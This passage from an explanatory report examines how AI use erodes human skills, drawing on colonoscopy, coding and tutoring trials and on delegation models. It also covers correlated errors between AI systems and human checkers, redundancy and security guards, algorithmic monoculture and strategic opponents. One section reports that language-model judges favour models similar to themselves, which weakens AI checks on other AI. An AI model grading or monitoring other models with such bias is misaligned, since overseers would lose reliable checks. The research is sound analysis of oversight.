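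The fall was also uneven. About two thirds of it came from the five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be chance. The centre with the highest starting rate also had the largest fall. Unusually good results tend to be followed by worse ones, with or without AI, because they are partly luck. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the larger falls at the better centres.

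*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a further objection, that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, as it should have if the doctors had lost skill. This objection is weak because the number did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is about the same proportion as the detection rate, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. A stronger objection is that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, as before, so any additional growths they missed were probably small.

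Three months is also a short time for doctors with decades of practice to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues likewise argue that their doctors' skills would not have drifted much in that time without AI. They suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the AI. If so, the doctors lost a habit of attention, which they might regain much faster than a skill. Sánchez classes the finding as a signal because it rests on a single study open to confounding.

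### Norwegian and Japanese colonoscopies

A later trial in Norway had a better design for the question. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven of the doctors were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had done more. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both this study and the Polish one.

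The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth. The Polish study counted confirmed adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian study counted polyps that looked at least 5 mm wide, so the levels are not comparable between countries.

| | Poland, 19 experienced doctors | Norway, 6 experienced doctors | Norway, 7 inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
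| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after exposure to it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the inexperienced doctors. Once it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. Between the first phase and the last, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

The non-significant change among the experienced doctors does not rule out a loss of skill, because the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were learning throughout, which could hide a loss caused by the AI. On average, their first-phase examinations came about 7 months after they joined the trial, and their last-phase ones about 24 months after. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

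Pedersen and colleagues think the timing explains why the two studies disagree. When researchers measured the Polish doctors without AI, the doctors were still using it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A loss of skill that exists only while people alternate between working with and without AI would appear in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, counts against this explanation. The hospital it covers installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms, so its doctors also alternated between working with and without it. Over three years and 4,712 matched patients, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues object that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could again hide a loss.

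The difference in what the researchers counted may matter more. The Norwegian trial ignored growths under 5 mm, and the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas after the change as before it. In both studies, then, detection of larger growths did not decline. Any real loss probably involved small growths that doctors find only by looking closely, and it may have lasted only while they were less attentive. These results come from a task in which doctors still perform the entire examination when the AI is on, so they never stop practicing.

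### Skills that people never acquire

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial in which the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and the researchers prompted half to use an AI assistant as well. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those with AI did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, a skill they would need to check an AI's work. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) adds that the AI saved little time on average, so these engineers learned less without working much faster. However, the quiz covered a single task and does not show what they would know after a year in the job.

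In another trial, with about a thousand high-school students, Bastani and colleagues gave some students a GPT-4 tutor for mathematics practice. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), these students scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students who never had the tutor, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the tutor was helping.

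Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect after about 15 minutes. In their first experiment, people worked on 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and people who could not do fractions could meet that threshold by asking the AI.

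A second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, replaced this rule with a test taken before anyone saw the AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant, so the first experiment probably overstated the harm. People who had used the AI also skipped more problems in both experiments, but in the second this difference could be due to chance.

The harm was concentrated among people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They were 61% of the AI group and solved 65% of the last three problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as those who had no AI. The few who had the AI but did not use it solved 89%, far more than the group without access, so part of these differences must come from the kinds of people who chose each approach. Such self-selection may also explain part of the result of the logic-puzzle experiment in *How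 AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), where participants who asked for help did worse once it was no longer available.

AI can also teach skills. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* reports that surgical trainees who practised stitching kidney wounds while an AI showed them an expert's movements outperformed other trainees in tests without the guidance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial with 968 people in which participants practised empathic conversation while an AI assessed and guided them, and improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. In both cases the learners did the task themselves and the AI guided them.

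Bastani and colleagues' students lost less skill when their AI tutor gave hints but withheld answers. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that restricting answers this way can prevent losses but has not yet made people better at working alone than those who had no AI.

People who learn a task with AI help may not notice what they have failed to learn. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who had played a game with AI help later played without it. They showed no reliable advantage over people who had never had help, yet they rated their own success higher. Those who did best with the AI tended to do worse without it. An employer who promotes people on their assisted results could therefore choose the wrong people as its fallback.

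### When delegation and skill feed on each other

These experiments last minutes or months. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model what could happen over a much longer time, as a person's skill and her use of an AI affect each other.

In the model, θ is her skill on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. The AI's skill is *a*, and *p* is the share of tasks she delegates to it. A task she does herself has an average loss of (1 − θ)², and a task she delegates has a loss of (1 − *a*)². Two equations describe how her skill and her delegation change:

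change in θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ]

change in *p* = κ*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − *a*)²]

In the first equation, she gains skill from the tasks she does herself, and gains it faster when she has more to learn. She loses skill from the tasks she delegates at a rate set by Δ, and loses it faster when she has more of it. In the second equation, the bracket is her loss minus the AI's. She delegates more when the AI does better than she does and less when it does worse, and κ sets how quickly she adjusts. The factors in front keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

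If she always delegated the same share *p* of her tasks, her skill would settle at (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*), wherever it started. With Δ = 2, which Huang and Vishnoi use in their illustrations, it would settle at 0.82 if she delegated 10% of her tasks and at 0.33 if she delegated half.

When a person adjusts how much she delegates to the AI based on the results she sees, there are two stable outcomes: she becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing, or she loses all her skill and delegates everything. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each. For a person as skilled as the AI, the boundary is at a delegated share of (1 − *a*)/(1 − *a* + Δ*a*), and it is never higher for less skilled people.

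Suppose her skill is 0.5 and she delegates 20% of her tasks. If the AI's skill is also 0.5, the boundary is at 33%, so she is below it. Practice makes her better than the AI, she notices this and delegates less, and she eventually becomes fully skilled.

If the same person instead uses a better AI, with a skill of 0.8, her skill still rises at first. But the AI does better than she does, so she delegates more and more, until the work she still does herself no longer makes up for what she forgets. The boundary for someone with a skill of 0.8 is at 11%, so for her it is at most 11%, and her 20% is above it. The better AI therefore leaves her with no skill at all.

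Huang and Vishnoi prove this in general. A more capable AI lowers the boundary, so more starting points lead to low skill. Beginners are the most exposed, because the boundary falls towards zero as skill does. In the paper's simulations, a more capable AI can also keep her results above what she would have achieved alone for much longer, so the warning comes later.

They also prove that, with any AI short of perfect, a person who starts out less skilled than the AI eventually performs worse than she would have done alone. This assumes that practice alone would eventually make her perfect. Many people instead level off, and today's best AI systems may already be better than most of them at some tasks. If she would have levelled off at a skill of 0.6, her loss working alone would be 0.16, while an AI with a skill of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04. Even if she lost all her skill, she would still be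 better off with the AI as long as it was unavailable less than 12.5% of the time. For people who would never have overtaken the AI, the main danger is therefore that it might be unavailable.

Huang and Vishnoi present the model as a description of possible patterns and have not fitted it to data. The two outcomes remain when they vary the model in several ways, though she keeps some skill in the worse outcome if she also learns from reading the AI's answers. Friction can also help. If she perceived a friction of 0.21 on every delegated task, she would treat the AI with a skill of 0.8 as if it had a skill of 0.5, which in the example is enough to bring her back to full skill.

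### Firms that pay to keep a fallback

Unlike the previous model, Singh and colleagues' model includes a firm that decides how much skill is worth keeping. The AI works with probability 1 − π and outperforms the worker when it does. When it fails, she does the task alone. The firm chooses how much of the work to route through her even when the AI is working. Routing more work through her lowers output now but builds the skill the firm will need later.

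The worker's skill holds steady when the share of tasks routed to her equals γ/(γ + φπ), where γ is the rate at which unused skill erodes, φ is the rate at which she learns by taking part, and π is the AI's failure rate. With the values Singh and colleagues use in an illustration (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), that share is 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. A more reliable AI gives her fewer chances to practise working alone, so the firm must involve her in more tasks to keep her skill from declining.

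A firm with no competitors for its workers involves them less in the work as it expects the AI to fail less often, because it will seldom need their skills. An AI that produces better work but fails just as often doesn't have this effect, because the workers' skills matter only when the AI fails. The firm involves its least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and cost less to bring up to a useful level.

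The pattern can reverse when workers can change jobs. Some workers prefer an employer who will teach them more, so a firm may invest most in those whose skill is already close to the AI's. But workers take their skill with them when they leave, so if they care little about what a job teaches them, firms invest less than a single firm would.

The two models differ on whether losing skill is a mistake. Huang and Vishnoi's worker gradually loses skill by following her latest results, while Singh and colleagues' firm weighs the future cost of a weaker fallback and sometimes accepts it. Real organisations can overlook that cost, especially when the savings appear in this year's budget but the weakness of the fallback becomes apparent only when the system fails.

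### What happens when the system goes away

Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher. The accountants in the study had used an automated accounting system, not an AI, continuously for more than a decade. When they lost the system, it became clear that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Other withdrawals have done little visible harm. The Norwegian doctors returned to their old detection rates. Zhou's hospital in California tried a colonoscopy AI for three months, found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with it and 41.8% without it, and did not keep it. These doctors had used the AI for a short time and had kept doing the examination themselves, whereas the accountants' software had done whole tasks for them for years. Whether the software does the whole task probably matters more than how long people use it, and most of today's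 AI agents are more like the accounting software than the colonoscopy aid in this respect.

An organisation that plans to retire an AI system can retrain its staff first, but an outage comes without warning and may stop every tool that depends on the same network or supplier. A hospital could have to read scans, check prescriptions and sort emergency patients without AI on the same morning, and it might have enough staff to cover any one of these tasks but not all three. Staff also have to be willing to work without AI. Many of the developers in METR's later trial, described earlier, held back tasks that they did not want to do without it.

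### Which skills to keep, and whether practice preserves them

Some skills may be safe to lose. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, so a doctor who has AI help in spotting growths can concentrate on showing the camera every part of the bowel. They compare this with calculators and autopilot. They think the change becomes dangerous only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is missing or wrong.

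The availability condition concerns whether an organisation can accept losing a skill when the AI is unavailable. It does not cover cases where staff need the same skill to use the AI well. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter printed beside van de Sande and colleagues', point out that current colonoscopy AI does not warn doctors who have left part of the bowel unseen or withdrawn the camera too quickly. The AI can mark only what the camera shows, so doctors who lose the skill of examining the whole bowel will do worse with the AI as well as without it. Engineers who cannot diagnose errors in code have a similar problem when they have to check an AI's code. It is safer for an organisation to give up a skill if its staff do not need it to operate the AI, check its work or take over from it.

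The usual proposal for maintaining the skills that staff must keep is regular work without the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of routine or simulated work with the AI off, and recording performance with and without it separately. Airline pilots similarly rehearse equipment failures in simulators. Singh and colleagues list other measures that institutions use, such as requiring staff to handle a minimum number of cases alone before they get access to the AI. They also report that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI on it.

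When doctors practise without the AI, the organisation gives up its benefit on those cases. Suppose a colonoscopy AI raises detection from 28.4% to 30% and is unavoidably absent for 5% of examinations. Doing another 10% without it lowers average detection by 0.16 points, but prevents a loss of 0.30 points if the practice keeps doctors' unaided detection at 28.4% instead of letting it slip to 22.4%. If the AI were absent for only 1% of examinations, the practice would prevent a loss of only 0.06 points, which is less than the 0.16 given up. The practice would also lower detection overall if the AI raised detection by 8 points, because the benefit given up would then be 0.80 points. Simulators look more attractive when practising without the AI would lower detection for real patients.

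The Polish study also raises doubt about whether practice without the AI prevents deskilling. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more practice than any hospital is likely to schedule, and their unassisted detection rate fell anyway. If they did lose skill, switching the AI off some of the time did not prevent it. If the rate fell because clinics were busier or the mix of patients changed, the study is no evidence that the doctors needed the practice. Mori told Lenharo that there is no established solution to deskilling yet.

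Days without AI might not be enough to maintain a doctor's skill, partly because a doctor who misses a growth usually does not find out. She would learn what she missed in a simulator or if a colleague repeated the examination. Trials of practice without AI should therefore compare practice with and without this kind of feedback.

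## Errors that the AI and its human checkers share

Staff who keep all their skills will still miss an AI's errors if they tend to make the same ones. A second safeguard helps only when it catches an error that the first one missed. When several safeguards fail together for the same reason, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

### What an imperfect second check can add

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues for adding a modest AI as a second check. The paper responds to a laboratory safety benchmark whose creators judged language models unsafe to deploy because the models did not score above 70% at identifying hazards. Suppose a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%, of hazards. The AI would then catch 70% of the researcher's misses, even though it misses more hazards than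 the researcher does. If a tired researcher missed half of all hazards, the same AI would reduce the share missed to 15%.

Radpour expects the AI's errors to differ from those of its human checkers because software does not tire, develop tunnel vision in an emergency or get used to cutting corners. Radpour cites as evidence a study in which diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% when clinicians worked with AI support.

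The 6% figure assumes that the researcher acts on every correct warning and looks just as carefully when the AI gives no warning. Otherwise the earlier formula for checked answers applies, and the pair's miss rate is the AI's miss rate of 30% times the share of the AI's misses that the researcher also misses. The researcher alone misses 20% of hazards, so the pair does worse than the researcher alone if that share exceeds 0.20/0.30, or two thirds. In the British mammography experiment described earlier, readers with AI prompts missed 61% of the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 29% without prompts. At that rate, the pair in this example would miss 18% of hazards, barely fewer than the researcher alone.

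An AI does harm when people check less carefully because it has flagged nothing, and shared blind spots mean that a smaller drop in care is enough. If the researcher looks as carefully as before, then even with shared blind spots the pair misses only hazards the researcher would have missed anyway, so at worst the AI adds nothing. If errors are independent, the researcher's miss rate on the hazards the AI misses has to rise from 20% to 67% before the AI does harm. If those hazards are hard ones that the researcher already misses half the time, it has to rise only from 50% to 67%.

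An AI that misses fewer hazards than people do cannot cause harm in this way as long as people act on its warnings, because the break-even share is then above 100%. The break-even share falls if people fail to act on some correct warnings. If they fail to act on a tenth of them, misses rise by 7 points and the break-even share is only 43% of the hazards the AI did not flag.

An AI that helps staff catch more hazards can still do net harm by raising false alarms. Suppose 10,000 cases include 100 hazards. Staff alone flag 80 of the hazards and 100 safe cases, and the AI flags 70 hazards and 495 safe cases. If staff act on a flag from either source and the errors are independent, they catch 94 hazards but raise about 490 more false alarms. The AI is then worth adding only if a false alarm does less than about 3% as much harm as catching a hazard does good. If staff relax enough to miss half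 of the hazards the AI misses, the total caught falls to 85 and the limit to about 1%.

Radpour treats a false alarm as friction and a missed hazard as a catastrophe. That may be right for static electricity near flammable gas, but it ignores how false alarms affect people's attention. In the gauge-watching experiment described earlier, students whose alarm gave many false warnings detected fewer failures than students with no alarm.

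Staff could reduce false alarms by acting only when both they and the AI flag a hazard. In this example, about 5 false alarms would remain, but staff would miss 44% of the hazards. The same AI can therefore more than double the misses if both flags are required, or cut them by 70% if one is enough.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification. The system runs the programs side by side and accepts the majority's answer. Software engineers have long hoped that separate teams would make independent errors, and the method greatly improves reliability if the programs fail on different inputs.

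Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other and accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

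Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 127 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' understanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer once the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and these shared faults involved programs from both universities.

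Redundancy still helped a great deal. A program chosen at random failed on about 700 of the million tests. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that at least two out of three randomly chosen programs would have failed together on about 37 tests, so voting would have cut failures by a factor of about 19. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have left about one failure. Anyone who assumed independence would have been right to use three programs but would have greatly overestimated their safety.

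Knight and Leveson said their result might not extend to other programs, and suggested holding off on N-version programming where failure could kill people until there was more evidence. Interest in the method has revived because language models write code cheaply, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Programs from one model may well share more faults than the programs Knight and Leveson's 27 students wrote.

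### Why independent work produces shared errors

Errors can coincide even if nobody copies anybody, because some cases are harder than others. The statistical model of Eckhardt and Lee shows this. Let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a particular case. Two programs written separately both fail on that case with probability θ². Averaged over all cases:

probability that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

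Assuming independence gives only the first term. The variance is positive unless every case is equally hard, and when it is positive, the two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs that come from different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

probability that both fail = (average θ for A) × (average θ for B) + covariance of the two

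The covariance is positive if the same cases are hard for both methods, and negative if the cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, the pair does better than it would with independent errors. People and AI systems work differently enough that this version suits them better.

The table applies it to the researcher who misses 20% of hazards and two AIs that each miss 30%. Half of the hazards are easy for people and half are hard, and the errors are independent within each half.

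| | Hazards easy for people | Hazards hard for people | All hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People miss | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| AI with the same difficulties misses | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| People and that AI both miss | 0.5% | 17.5% | 9% |
| AI with opposite difficulties misses | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| People and that AI both miss | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3% |

Both AIs would get the same benchmark score, but one leaves three times as many hazards undetected as the other. Adding a second person with the same pattern of misses as the first would leave about 6% of hazards undetected, so an organisation that can afford a second reader should choose that person over the AI that tends to miss the same hazards.

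People and AI systems do seem to find many of the same questions hard, at least on written questions. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, people's majority answer was wrong on about 50% of questions overall but on about 71% of the questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong. The majority answer and the model were both wrong on about 22% of questions, compared with the 16% expected if their errors were independent.

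The models also give a worst case, which according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* is the Eckhardt and Lee result when the covariance is not negative. Two different methods therefore have an advantage over using the same method twice, if they are about equally reliable. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) finds clear evidence that diverse programs improve reliability somewhat, but no agreement on how much, because it is hard to measure how far the failures of a particular pair depend on each other.

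### When more guards mean less security

Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding a safeguard often affects the existing ones, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that it does so only when people relax. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials were rushing to post more guards at nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that this could backfire through common-mode failure, shirking and overconfidence.

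Common-mode failure arises when a new component can damage the old ones. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces a passage in which Sagan imagines aircraft on which 40% of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the other engines too. Suppose each engine fails on 1% of flights and one engine is enough to fly. A plane then crashes on 1% of flights if it has one engine, 0.8% if it has two and 1.2% if it has three. A second engine helps only if fewer than half of engine failures spread. A new guard who secretly works for the attackers poses the same kind of risk. An AI safeguard that can delete records or block staff by itself could pose a similar risk, since its failures could disable existing safeguards.

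Shirking means that people take less care because they expect others to catch what they miss. Norman (2004) suspects in *With safety and security, more can be less* that shirking is partly why more than 100 reviewers missed the upside-down switches that apparently caused NASA's Genesis spacecraft to crash.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows how much the damage from shirking depends on the assumed rate of shirking. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplies each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for every guard added. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

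| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Only Sagan's version makes a larger force much worse than a single guard. Even there, adding a second guard clearly helps, and would still help unless each guard's effectiveness fell from 75% to below 50%. Bunn considers the multiplicative versions more plausible because so many sites employ large guard forces, and points out that nobody has published data on the true rate.

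Overconfidence means taking bigger risks because a backup exists. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Managers at the company that made its booster rockets first supported postponing the launch, because cold could stop a rubber seal from working. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that the joint had a second seal, but the cold affected both seals. Other explanations of the decision stress pressure to launch or NASA's gradual acceptance of risk, so the example does not prove much by itself. An organisation would be overconfident in the same way if it gave staff twice as many files because an AI was now checking them too.

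Sagan's critics mostly dispute how widely his argument applies. Bunn notes that Sagan never recommends against adding guards, and describes ways that more guards can help. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run, a larger force can require two people for every critical task, and one traitor matters much less among 20 guards than among five. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, considers redundancy of little relevance to nuclear security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a generic security system. The results supported Sagan's concerns about common-mode failure and shirking, but not overconfidence.

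The argument does not apply to a safeguard that cannot damage the others, does not change how carefully people work, and does not lead the organisation to take more risk. Adding an AI is safer than adding a human guard in one respect, because software does not become less careful when it has a human backup. The people working with it still can, but hiding the AI's verdict until they have given their own, as in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study described earlier, helps prevent this.

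### Language models that make the same mistakes

Some organisations use a second AI as the checker, hoping that a model from another company will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

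| | Helm leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Average share of joint errors with the same wrong answer | 60% | 42% |
| Share expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs that agreed more than chance | 97.5% | 100% |

Random picking is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for this. Whatever its cause, the excess agreement is still a problem for anyone who treats two matching answers as confirmation.

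Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, only 2% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. If instead both are wrong on the same 10% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, about 8% of the agreed answers are wrong. A person who sees two models agree can make the same mistake as the physician who treated an AI's matching flag as independent evidence.

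Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. But more accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after controlling for developer. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5 more percentage points of agreement, more than twice the increase associated with sharing a developer. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

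Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. Their measure, CAPA, uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer:

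CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A similarity score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they agree completely. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. The rise was barely related to how hard the questions were, which suggests that difficulty does not fully explain it.

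Models also tend to give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the right answers. Models more similar to the judge tended to score higher, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, since better models deserve higher scores, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for accuracy. One judge marked 71% of answers right for a smaller model from its own family and 67% for a rival model that was more accurate on the same questions.

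Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models from 2024 or earlier, so their exact figures are weak evidence of how often current models fail together on long tasks. Goel and colleagues also did not establish that similarity causes the generous grading, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without making it worse. Neither study compared the models' errors with those of a human checker. An organisation choosing between a second model and a person would need that comparison, because a person can be the better checker despite being less accurate, if their errors differ enough from those of the AI being checked.

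### One model for many organisations

Organisations that use the same AI can be worse off collectively, even if each is right to adopt it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each hire one person from the same applicants. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each firm can have its own staff rank the applicants or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's staff. The two firms' staff err independently, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

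If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second must take its second choice, but if both use their staff, it still gets its first choice whenever the firms disagree about who is best. An independent ranking may also put first a strong applicant whom the other ranking placed too low.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when two competing firms rank applicants with the same algorithm instead of their own staff, the loss of independence can outweigh the gain in accuracy. The proof assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, the first choice in either is better on average than the second choice in the same ranking. It also assumes that a firm does better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the staff that each firm does best to adopt, whatever the other does, even though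 both would be better off if neither had it.

The losses in their worked examples are small. With two firms and three applicants, the algorithm lowers the total value of the people hired by about 4%. With three firms and four applicants, it lowers the average value of a hire from 0.552 to 0.551. Sharing an algorithm is harmless if it is accurate enough, and in one standard model of ranking errors, sharing never makes a difference. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that any number of firms, each choosing its own best source of advice, get at least half of the greatest possible total value if every source is more likely to put two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. If some advice breaks that condition, the guarantee weakens gradually as the bias grows, and it disappears only if the bias can be arbitrarily large.

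Kim and colleagues tested these ideas by having 20 language models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulating a market in which firms used the ratings to hire. As the theory predicts, firms were worst at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same model. They did best when each used a recent model from a different developer. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection of models, but they were also more accurate, which mattered more in that comparison.

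When 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants ranked highest by a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the applicants the models left without interviews may have been unsuitable. Applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better when all firms used one model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose.

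In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a firm that tested the shared algorithm on its own would not detect the loss. It would see a gain, because each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. The loss appears only in comparison with a market where neither firm uses the algorithm, and once both have adopted it, neither can observe that market.

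## Opponents who learn how the system decides

In security and fraud control, somebody is usually trying to defeat the system. An adaptive opponent observes how it decides and changes behaviour to defeat it. A system that outperformed the baseline in testing can therefore perform worse than the baseline later, even though the software has not changed.

Developers measure accuracy on past cases, and the people in those cases had no reason to fool a system that did not exist yet. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that wants to admit pupils who will do well. The number of books in the parents' home predicts success at school, so a model trained on past pupils would rely on it. But once parents knew this, they could fill an attic with unread books. The number of books would then be a poor predictor of new applicants' success, although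 the model had learned the old pattern correctly.

### Rules that other people can see

The theorem that free information cannot hurt applies to one person deciding alone. When several people can react to the same information, all of them can end up worse off. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, concluded that a community whose members can only trade with each other should pay nothing to learn in advance which of several possible futures will happen.

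The information can even do harm. Suppose two farmers know that exactly one of their harvests will fail, and that each is equally likely to lose theirs. They can agree to share the surviving harvest, worth 100, which guarantees each of them 50. If they see a perfect forecast before they sign, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Each farmer then faces an even chance of 100 or nothing, so anyone who dislikes risk would prefer to have no forecast.

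An organisation that follows a predictable rule gives its opponents this kind of information. Game theorists model the situation as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before choosing a response. An and Tambe use the example below in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG)*. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff, and the second is the follower's.

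| | Follower chooses c | Follower chooses d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses a | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Leader chooses b | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, the leader chooses a, because it gives her more than b whatever the follower does. He then does best with c, and she gets 3. If she instead commits to b and he can see it, he chooses d and she gets 4. If she commits to tossing a coin between a and b, he still expects more from d than from c (1 against 0.5), and she gets 4.5 on average.

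A leader who commits to a strategy first can benefit when the follower sees it, because she can choose it with his reaction in mind. An organisation that installs a model trained on past cases also commits to a rule, but it has usually chosen the rule as if nobody would react.

In an example from *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018), two guards protect four targets, and the attacker watches the guards before choosing where to strike.

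| Target | Attacker's payoff if unguarded | Attacker's payoff if guarded | Defender's payoff if unguarded | Defender's payoff if guarded | Best share of time to guard it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | −2 | −1 | 33% |
| 3 | 4 | −4 | −3 | 0 | 50% |
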